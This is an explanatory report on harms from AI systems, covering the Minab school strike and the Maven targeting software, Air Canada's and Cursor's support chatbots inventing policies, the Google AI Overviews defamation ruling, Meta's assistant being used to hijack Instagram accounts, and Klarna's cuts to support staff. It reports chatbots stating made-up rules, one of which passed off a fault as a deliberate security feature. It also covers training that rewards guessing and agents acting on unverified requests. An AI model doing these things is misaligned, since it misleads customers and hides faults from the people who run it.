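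American officials have given different accounts of the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran and suggested it had Tomahawks, which it is not known to have. Within a week, two officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, and Hegseth said the United States "never" targets civilians. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The base next door may well have been active, but that would not make a separate, walled school a lawful target. In June Trump said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and on 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By then, according to the officials, the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for some time, and some staff had known within hours of the strike that the missiles were American.

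The White House and the State Department both rejected the UN report. The State Department noted that the United States had left the Human Rights Council and said "we do not give credibility to findings in this report", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response addressed the evidence about Minab. The mission also urged the United States to compensate the victims in full, Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported.

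By early December 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its own report. In October, advisers to Hegseth had told staff they intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. The elections have passed, and the official position has not changed. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to say the investigation was incomplete, and the requirement would not by itself make the report public. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

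In November, Massie also introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One cited the strike on Minab and accused him of ignoring laws that require US forces to minimise civilian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). Hegseth denied wrongdoing, and House Republicans blocked the measure, CBS News reported in *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?*.

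### Whether rules on autonomous weapons would apply

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would not have prevented the strike. The 2023 version generally requires senior officials to approve such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, fits this definition. The Tomahawks in Minab do not, because they flew to coordinates that officers had chosen. Maven does not fit either, because it recommends targets but cannot fire at them.

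The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is mainly about what the weapon allows people to do, and the Tomahawk allowed the officers who approved the wrong building plenty of time for judgment before launch. One could still argue that judgment based on a ten-year-old record is not appropriate.

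New international rules may have the same gap. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Earlier drafts from these talks described autonomous weapons as those that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. If the experts keep that description, the rules will not cover a strike like the one on Minab. Requiring human approval would not help either, because people approved the Minab strike.

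The experts could widen the rules to cover software that recommends targets. One argument for this is that human approval can become a formality, as it reportedly did with Lavender's lists. But a definition broad enough to include Maven might also include digital maps and ordinary databases, which armed forces use in almost every strike. Governments that resist binding rules even for fully autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept such a broad definition. The wider rules would also miss the same error in a strike that officers planned from a printed list.

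The existing law of war applies whatever tools an army uses. Human Rights Watch points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. "Feasible" is hard to apply because the law sets no maximum age for a target record and does not say how many reviews a school-sized building next to a base should get. Bo argues that failing to set up the software to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If courts or military lawyers accepted that view, the general duty would become something an officer could check before a strike, for example by confirming that the software was set to reject entries above a certain age.

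Hudson proposes a different rule, requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that causes grave civilian harm. A pause could not have saved the children in Minab, but it could have protected people near other sites with outdated entries. Some Pentagon staff knew on the first day that the strike had been American, and US forces hit thousands more targets over the following weeks. The new check that Palantir built into Maven has already caught some anomalies, according to the person familiar with it, so the school was probably not the only target based on faulty intelligence.

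## Air Canada's chatbot and liability for wrong answers

In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had travelled. Air Canada did not allow this, and in February 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02. Lawyers still cite the case when a company disowns its chatbot's mistakes. Language models have since made such mistakes harder to prevent, because a model can generate a policy that nobody at the company wrote.

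### Two answers on the same website

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the close family, on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that anyone who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, according to which the airline did not accept requests after travel.

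Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a flight back five days later, for C$1,640.36 in total. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February. After seeing a screenshot of the reply, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

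Air Canada wrongly assumed that its chatbot's answers matched its policy. Its argument also relied on the false assumption that customers would check those answers against another page. Customers who get a clear answer have little reason to look for a second one, and they normally take a link to mean that the linked page supports the answer.

### The five elements of the claim

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that relying on it caused a loss.

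Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer requires the business to take reasonable care that what it tells people is accurate. The chatbot's reply was inaccurate because it contradicted the airline's own page.

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused it from mistakes by its telephone staff. Rivers wrote that the argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) repeats a report that Air Canada said the chatbot was responsible for its own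 statements, but that was Rivers's interpretation of the vaguer argument recorded in the decision.

On negligence, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He therefore found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot.

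The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada built or tested the chatbot, so he inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. Another company might dispute negligence by showing it tested its chatbot's answers regularly and corrected errors quickly.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but did not submit the relevant part. That defence failed for lack of evidence, so the decision does not settle whether a well-drafted term could protect an airline.

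Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so he used the C$380 from the phone call, added taxes and charges, and awarded the difference from the price Moffatt paid, C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He refused to deduct a C$200 coupon because Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline had no proof otherwise. The award is C$20 too low because the decision contains two C$10 addition errors; its itemised figures give a difference of C$670.88.

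An award of this size gives a company little financial reason to correct its chatbot. Suppose 100 passengers had lost the same amount and only Moffatt had claimed. Air Canada would have paid C$812 and kept about C$64,000 from the other 99.

### An unknown chatbot and a ruling that binds no other court

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the reply in advance, perhaps under an older policy. The decision contains no evidence that the software made up the policy, although PYMNTS calls it fabricated. An employee only has to correct a prewritten reply once, whereas a language model may give 99 customers the right answer and the next one a false policy.

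The legal reasoning applies either way, because Rivers asked only whether the information was accurate and who was responsible for it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Rivers decided this one on written submissions, without a hearing, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to other legal academics five days after the decision, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial, but expected many similar cases to follow.

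### Cursor's invented rule

Cursor is an AI-assisted code editor made by the American startup Anysphere. In April 2025 some customers found that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One wrote to support and got an email from "Sam", who said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature", eWeek reported. The customer posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and a wave of cancellations followed, according to Fortune.

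Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a bot. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit and wrote that customers were free to use several machines. He added that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating (quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*).

Air Canada's customers could have found the correct rule on another page, but Cursor's customers had no page to check, because companies don't announce that they have no rule on a subject. Even a careful customer who found nothing about devices on Cursor's website might have concluded that the policy was too new to appear there.

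The invented rule also hid what was probably a technical fault. Because the bot explained the customer's problem as a deliberate feature, nobody had a reason to pass the report to an engineer. The company found out quickly because customers complained in public. If they had believed the bot and quietly cancelled, the company might have gone on losing them without knowing why.

### How a language model states a policy that does not exist

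A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the question and what it has written so far, and the software picks one of the more likely pieces. The model learned these probabilities from an enormous amount of text. In that text, when someone asks about a strange logout, support staff usually give a reason, often security.

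A reply that blames a security rule is therefore likely whether or not the company has one. The software doesn't check the reply against the company's policies unless it includes a separate step to look them up. The model's earlier words also affect its later ones, so once it has written that the logouts are intentional, it is more likely to cite a specific rule about devices than to say that it doesn't know.

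Training can make such admissions rarer. Suppose developers score a model's answers in practice tests, with one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and honesty earns nothing, so training under this scoring rewards guessing. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average score for a guess that is right with probability *p* becomes:

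*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Guessing then raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. The penalty should be higher for a support bot, because a false promise can cost far more than a transfer to a human agent. With a penalty of nine points, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

PYMNTS uses "confabulation" for cases where a model fills a gap with something that sounds right, and reserves "hallucination" for outputs such as a made-up citation or a wrong number. Most writers, including Fortune's, use "hallucination" for both. A customer can't tell an invented policy from a real one by its wording, because the model has learned to write in the style of real policies.

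### What grounding cures

Companies reduce this risk by basing the model's answers on their own documents. When a customer asks a question, software searches those documents for relevant passages, adds them to the model's input and instructs the model to answer only from them. If Air Canada's chatbot had worked this way and the search had found the bereavement page, the model would have had the correct rule in its input. Staff can also change the answers by editing a page instead of retraining the model.

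However, the search can fail. If a customer writes "my grandmother died, can I get some money back?", it may miss a page that uses only the word "bereavement". There may also be no relevant document, as with Cursor's device rule. The search might then return a loosely related page about account security, and the model could still invent a rule from it. A well-designed system would pass such a question to a person.

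Even with the right passage, the model may apply it wrongly to a particular customer. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, after the outbound flight but a day before the return flight. Air Canada's page ruled out requests once travel "has been completed", and it is unclear whether that covers someone who has flown out but not yet back. The tribunal did not discuss this question. A chatbot that quoted the page accurately would still have had to interpret the wording or state that it couldn't.

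Grounding also makes the accuracy of the documents more important. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 customers a month ask an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. Without grounding, the model misstates the policy to 5% of them, or 20 people. Grounding lowers that to 1%, or four people. But if the airline changes the policy and forgets to update the page, a perfectly grounded model misleads all 400 every month until someone notices. The target database behind the Minab strike had the same weakness, because every reviewer relied on the same outdated entry.

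A check outside the model can catch some of the remaining errors. Software could hold back any reply that mentions a refund, a price or a deadline unless it matches an entry in a table that staff maintain. More customers would have to wait for a person, and staff would need to review the table regularly.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, which summarize web pages alongside search results, can be wrong even though the sources are available. According to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, some overviews falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and dubious subscriptions because the system had confused them with other firms.

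On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Some news reports give the date as 12 June, but The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) had appeared by 9 June.

German law had long protected search engines from most liability for the pages they list. The Munich court did not extend that protection to AI Overviews for three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The summaries are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims of false summaries without a legal remedy.

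Google argued, much as Air Canada had, that people can verify what they read. The court rejected this argument. ASIS International reported that the court also found that a disclaimer advising users to check the information was not enough to protect the company.

The case only partly resembles Moffatt's. The publishers objected to what Google was telling other people about them, not to anything they had relied on themselves, and they won an order to stop, whereas Moffatt won compensation. Google plans to appeal the ruling, which Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, called "a preliminary decision" in remarks quoted in PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

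### When a wrong answer does not bind the company

A company does not have to honour everything its chatbot writes. An article on the legal website Mondaq argues that a chatbot's lack of authority to waive a fee or change a contract can matter a great deal, because a mistaken statement does not automatically become a term of the contract. The customer may still have some other claim, depending partly on whether it was reasonable to believe the chatbot.

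Supporters of a New York State bill have cited an incident in which a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a vehicle for one dollar. A buyer could hardly claim to have taken that price seriously. A 90-day refund window is easier to believe, because an airline might have such a rule.

Rivers compensated Moffatt for a loss and did not hold that the chatbot had changed Air Canada's policy. The loss was nearly equal to the promised discount, but in other cases the difference between compensating a loss and enforcing a promise would matter. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises a free upgrade to a passenger who has already bought a non-refundable ticket. The passenger would get the upgrade if the promise bound the airline, but would probably get nothing in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, having spent no money because of the promise.

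How a company presents its chatbot also affects what customers can reasonably believe. The Mondaq article contrasts a bot that gives office hours on a public page with one that addresses customers by name inside their accounts and states a payment deadline. A general warning about errors probably counts for less in the second case, especially if it is hard to reach a person.

A chatbot can also cause legal trouble without saying anything false. If a bank customer types "That transfer was not mine", a bot may reply but never forward the message to the staff who handle disputes. Under Regulation E, an American rule on electronic payments, even a spoken report of an error can oblige the bank to investigate if it contains the required details. Whether a chat message counts depends on the circumstances. For formal disputes over credit bills, another American rule, Regulation Z, generally requires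 written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A chat message may not qualify, but if the bot says it has opened a dispute, the customer may let the deadline pass. Support agents that can change accounts themselves, as Meta's assistant could when thieves stole Instagram accounts, pose different risks.

### New York City's proposed rules

On 20 October 2026 New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules for automated customer service, including chatbots and telephone menus. The rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A company would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine and offer a way to reach a person in a single step. If nobody is available, it would have to explain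 how else to get human help. A company that fails to provide this access would be presumed to have acted deceptively, though it could try to rebut that presumption (National Law Review, *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*). It would also have to keep records of these conversations for three years.

Disclosure would have helped Cursor's customers, who might have doubted Sam's email if they had known a bot wrote it. Access to a person is less certain to correct wrong answers. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking and still did not learn the real rule, because a customer who believes an answer has no reason to ask again. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, says human staff may also be tied to scripts or lack the authority to solve the problem. He warns that the cost of complying may raise prices.

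The proposal would also stop companies from escaping responsibility for breaking the law by blaming their technology, which would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. Nor could companies advertise customer service and then respond with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). It is unclear whether a single wrong answer would be a violation. Steven Fulop, who heads a business group in the city, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem, and warned of more lawsuits.

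New York's proposed rules would probably not help an American passenger in Moffatt's position. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), they would not cover airlines or national banks, which come under federal jurisdiction. National Law Review treats the question of whether they would cover banks as unresolved.

The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones, which is low for a large company. Private lawsuits could cost far more. The POWER Act, a separate city bill, would let consumers sue as a group, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and breaches of the chatbot rules might count as violations. A company that misled 100 customers could then owe up to $250,000.

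According to Shore News Network's *New York wants to hold chat bot companies liable for bad information*, the state bill that cites the one-dollar car would stop companies from disclaiming liability for chatbot errors that cause a financial loss, but let them avoid it by correcting the error and remedying the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. Under such a law, Air Canada could have avoided liability by paying Moffatt within 30 days of receiving the screenshot.

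In 2023 the city released its own chatbot to help business owners check local regulations. According to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*, when journalists tested it the next year, it answered that businesses could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would shut it down, partly to save money. The proposed rules define customer service as help from a merchant to a consumer, so they would not have applied to the city's chatbot.

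The rules were still a proposal in late November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Infobae reports that the city is accepting comments until 18 December and that the department can then revise the text before adopting it.

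## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

Air Canada's chatbot could only answer questions, so a mistake did no harm until a customer relied on it. A support agent that can also reset passwords does harm as soon as it acts on the wrong request, and the victim may never have used it. In the spring of 2026, outsiders used an AI support tool at Meta, which owns Instagram, to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts, by the company's count. The account owners were not in those chats, so they had no chance to question the tool's answers.

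### An assistant that could reset passwords

Meta released its AI support assistant widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) wrote in the announcement that people with account problems need "a solution — not just a suggestion". The assistant could report scams, reset passwords, and change privacy and profile settings, first on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. It usually replied in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

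People who cannot log in are the hardest to help safely. They want the assistant's help because they have no evidence to show that they own the account, whereas people who are already logged in have shown some, usually a password.

Meta had promised that account recovery would be secure as well as easy. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) described systems that recognised a user's usual devices and locations, and an optional selfie video to confirm identity. In its March announcement, Meta said that AI had also stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Within weeks, thieves were taking over Instagram accounts in much the same way. The thefts don't show that this AI failed, because it was a separate system for enforcing Meta's rules and the company was still testing it.

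Meta also wrote that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions. Its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, and did not include password resets for locked-out users.

### Forty-four days

The thefts began on 17 April and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

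Instructions spread more widely on Telegram on the last weekend of May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian messages then appeared on the Obama White House's account, which had posted nothing since 2017, and on the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Other victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and the home-security firm SimpliSafe. Some thieves wanted the usernames themselves, because short ones can sell for large sums.

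Internal Meta documents give a larger total than the official filing. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the documents list about 34,000 affected accounts, and that outsiders got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. For the other 14,000, the outsiders probably reset the passwords but did not manage to log in.

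The official figure of 20,225 covers users who had no two-factor protection, whose passwords someone reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider probably entered. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls this kind of count an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the logins. Outsiders could have read private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. In some cases they could also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June.

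Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the problem, so almost all of the delay was in noticing it. It cancelled the outstanding reset links, then made the affected users prove their identity and choose new passwords. The total of 20,225 accounts over 44 days averages about 460 a day, though the thefts were probably concentrated in the last weekend.

### Whether two-factor protection worked

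Two-factor authentication requires both the password and a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, outsiders who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned this protection on. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published a video of the takeovers also said their method failed on protected accounts. But Engadget, citing security researchers, wrote that the method worked on protected accounts too.

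Meta and the hackers are more convincing here. The hackers had little reason to play down what they could do, and Engadget published its article before Meta explained the flaw. Outsiders could apparently still change the password of a protected account, so an owner whose password stopped working might well have reported a takeover.

Meta's count of 20,225 leaves out every account with two-factor protection, so it can't show whether Engadget's sources were right. If they were, the true number could be higher.

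### A check that did not work

A website normally lets people reset a forgotten password by sending a link to the email address on file. This tests identity because only the account's owner should be able to read that mailbox. If the site sends the link to an address the requester has just supplied, opening it doesn't show that the requester owns the account.

According to press reports, the assistant attached outsiders' addresses to other people's accounts. According to Meta's letter, reset links went to addresses that did not belong to the accounts. In both versions, nothing compared the new address with the one on file. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which should have rejected the requests. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Isaac and Tan that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. The notice to users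 mentions only a bug in "our account recovery system" and does not mention AI.

The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* attributes the hijackings to the assistant treating whoever was chatting as the account's owner. If Meta's explanation is correct, the false assumption was that another part of the system had checked this. Some staff at US Central Command made a similar mistake before the Minab strike by expecting Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

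Meta has an interest in defending its AI products, and outsiders cannot inspect the code to verify its explanation. Even if the explanation is true, it does not excuse the design. Meta built both the assistant and the check, and it let strangers start a password reset on someone else's account with only that check to stop them. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls" (Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*).

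Other experts told Reuters that the attack was a kind of prompt injection. That description doesn't fit well if Meta is right, because the tool was supposed to help people reset their passwords.

### Why a better model would not be enough

A thief often changes the email address on a stolen account, so the real owner may have to request recovery through a new address. Someone trying to steal an account makes the same request. The two messages can be identical, and then even the most skilled reader can't tell which came from the owner. A more capable model could ask follow-up questions, but a well-prepared thief may know the owner's birthday and home town.

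A better model might still catch clumsy thieves. Suppose one refused 95% of fraudulent requests, and a thief could try 20 times with the same independent chance each time. The thief would get through with a probability of:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A limit of two attempts, enforced outside the model, would cut this to about 10%.

Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that human customer support staff also fall for such tricks, though The Next Web wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. A clerk who can change any address on request is also a risk, but would do damage more slowly.

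### Permissions in ordinary code

The safest arrangement is for the model to pass on a request and for ordinary code to decide whether to carry it out. An agent's password reset could work in at least two ways. In one, the model supplies the account name and an email address, and a separate check compares that address with the one on file. If the check fails to run, the link can go to a stranger. In the other, the model supplies only the account name, and the code looks up the address. If the lookup fails, no link goes out, and nothing a thief types can change where a link is sent. Meta's description of the bug suggests something like the first design.

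The code also needs its own record of what the person in the chat has proved, for example by entering a password or a code from a registered phone. The model must not be able to edit that record. Each action can then require a certain level of proof, as in this illustration:

| Request | Harm if a stranger asks | Proof the code could require |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a setting | None | None |
| Send a reset link to the address on file | An unwanted email | None, since the link goes to the owner |
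| Change the address while logged in | Loss of the account | The password again, and a code sent to the old address |
| Change the address while locked out | Loss of the account | Proof of identity, a warning to the old address, a waiting period and a person's approval |

Like the loss limits on simulated trading agents, these rules work outside the model. Meta chose a remedy of this kind. It told Nebraska that it would correct the comparison of email addresses before relaunching the tool and would review similar recovery systems on its other services. By 12 June it had told users that the bug was fixed.

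The last row requires a human reviewer because some of the harm, such as a thief reading private messages, cannot be undone. The reviewer must see evidence from outside the chat, such as the account's login history or an identity document, because the chat alone gives the reviewer no more information than the model had. A selfie video can help when the account contains photographs of its owner, but not when the account belongs to a company like Sephora.

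A waiting period delays genuine owners. If a thief already controls the account, a two-day wait gives the thief two more days to use it, so the site would also have to freeze posts and messages while it checks the claim. Anyone could then freeze a rival's account by filing a false claim, unless the site asked for some proof first.

Some companies avoid the problem by giving agents less power. According to The Next Web, customers of the business-software firm Salesforce have been reluctant to let its agents take actions with financial consequences, such as issuing refunds.

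### Regulators and courts

Meta notified state authorities, including those in Maine, where it counted 30 affected users, and Nebraska, where it counted 37. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine or inquiry over the thefts, and no court appears to have ruled on them. *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, published on ClassActionU, a site about class actions, describes the incident but is not a lawsuit.

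Such cases can take years. In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over a breach of about 29 million Facebook accounts that the company had reported in September 2018.

In an older American lawsuit, users say Meta did too little to help them recover hacked accounts. A federal judge dismissed their complaint in January 2026 but let them amend it, and rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service protected the company, according to Daily Journal's *Meta can't rely on terms of service to bar hacked account lawsuit* (2026). The users were opposing another motion to dismiss in late May, just before the Instagram thefts became public.

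### People who could not reach anyone

That lawsuit also shows that Meta had reason to automate support. According to *Meta Platforms Sued Over 'Repeated Failure' to Protect Facebook Accounts*, the complaint alleges that the company "decimated" its support staff in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 and did nothing for people who had lost their accounts. Meta admitted in December 2025 that its support "hasn't always met expectations". A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security wrote that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks. For someone in that position, an assistant that answers in five seconds and can reset a password is a large improvement. Without the power to act, it could only offer advice they may already have tried.

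However, the evidence that Meta's assistant helped is weak. After the thefts, the company said its support agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% the previous year. But in December it had described the 30% as a relative rise in the success rate, and credited changes to the whole recovery process. It was still testing the assistant then, and only on Facebook. A relative rise is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 20 of every 100 people had recovered their accounts before, a 30% rise would bring that to 26 and leave 74 locked out.

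Human review of the riskiest requests might have been affordable. The 34,000 affected accounts come to about 770 a day over the 44 days. At ten minutes each, reviewing one request per account would have taken about 130 hours a day, or 16 people working eight-hour shifts. Genuine requests would increase that workload, perhaps many times over, and Meta has not said how many it receives. But only people who had lost every other proof of ownership would need this review. With two-factor protection, more people would need it, because some lose the phone that receives their codes.

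404 Media, the technology news site that first reported the flaw, wrote that people whose accounts had been stolen could find no way to reach a human. The assistant was supposed to solve that problem. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took five to ten minutes to restore her account, though that may not be typical.

Months later, Meta disabled the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, and she lost almost 20 years of photographs and contacts. She said that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and that she could reach only chatbots, even after paying for support, according to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of memories belonging to one woman*. Her plan cost $14.99 a month, and *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram* (2026) reported that Meta's website mentioned contact with a human agent only for plans at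 $149.99 and $499.99. Meta had said in March that people would keep a key role in some decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts, but Ault had no way of knowing whether a person had looked at hers.

Meta did not slow its automation after the thefts. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, the company decided "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. In August, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) announced that an AI assistant had become the main route to support for outside developers who build on Meta's services.

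## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the replacement of support staff

A company that automates customer support also makes assumptions about the work its staff do. Klarna, the Swedish payments firm, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both cut human support staff because software was taking over customers' requests. Both later admitted a misjudgment, though neither blamed a fault in the software. Klarna's chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and too little on quality. Commonwealth Bank had underestimated how much work would be left for people.

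### Klarna's numbers

Klarna launched its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, worldwide in early 2024. A month later, it published the figures that made the assistant famous. CX Foundation (2026) writes that Klarna has since deleted the press release, but OpenAI lists the same claims. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and matching human agents' satisfaction scores. It also said that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

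Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has since updated some of these figures. The May 2025 column below comes from *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025), and the November column comes from CXM's (2025) report on an earnings call.

| | February 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" | – |
| Share of customer-service chats | Two thirds | Two thirds | – |
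| Equivalent full-time agents | 700 | 800 | 853 |
| Financial benefit | $40 million expected in 2024 | – | About $60 million saved |

The first two columns are hard to reconcile. Each equivalent agent stood for about 3,300 conversations a month in 2024 but about 1,600 errands a month in 2025. One errand may take several conversations, or the first month may have been unusually busy. The assistant may also have moved on to questions that used to take people longer. By May 2025 it could tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at first. Without knowing how Klarna converts chats into equivalent agents, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

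The speed comparison has also changed. In 2024 Klarna compared the assistant with the 11 minutes customers had needed before it existed, when human agents answered every kind of question. Kantrowitz's account compares it with human agents' current average, which it still gives as 11 minutes. If human agents now handle mostly the harder chats, their average should have risen, so Klarna was probably repeating the old figure.

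### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which republished a Bloomberg interview. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. In September, as Klarna listed its shares in New York, he said the company had "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs with AI and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

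The 700 agents were never Klarna's employees, although news reports described Klarna as firing its support staff, replacing them with a chatbot and then hiring them back. The agents worked for outsourcing firms, and Klarna bought less of their time. Siemiatkowski later said that the firms had moved the agents to other work, so nobody had lost a job, Customer Experience Dive reported. He did not employ them, however, and is not the best source on what happened to them. Separately, Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to a filing quoted by Banking Dive.

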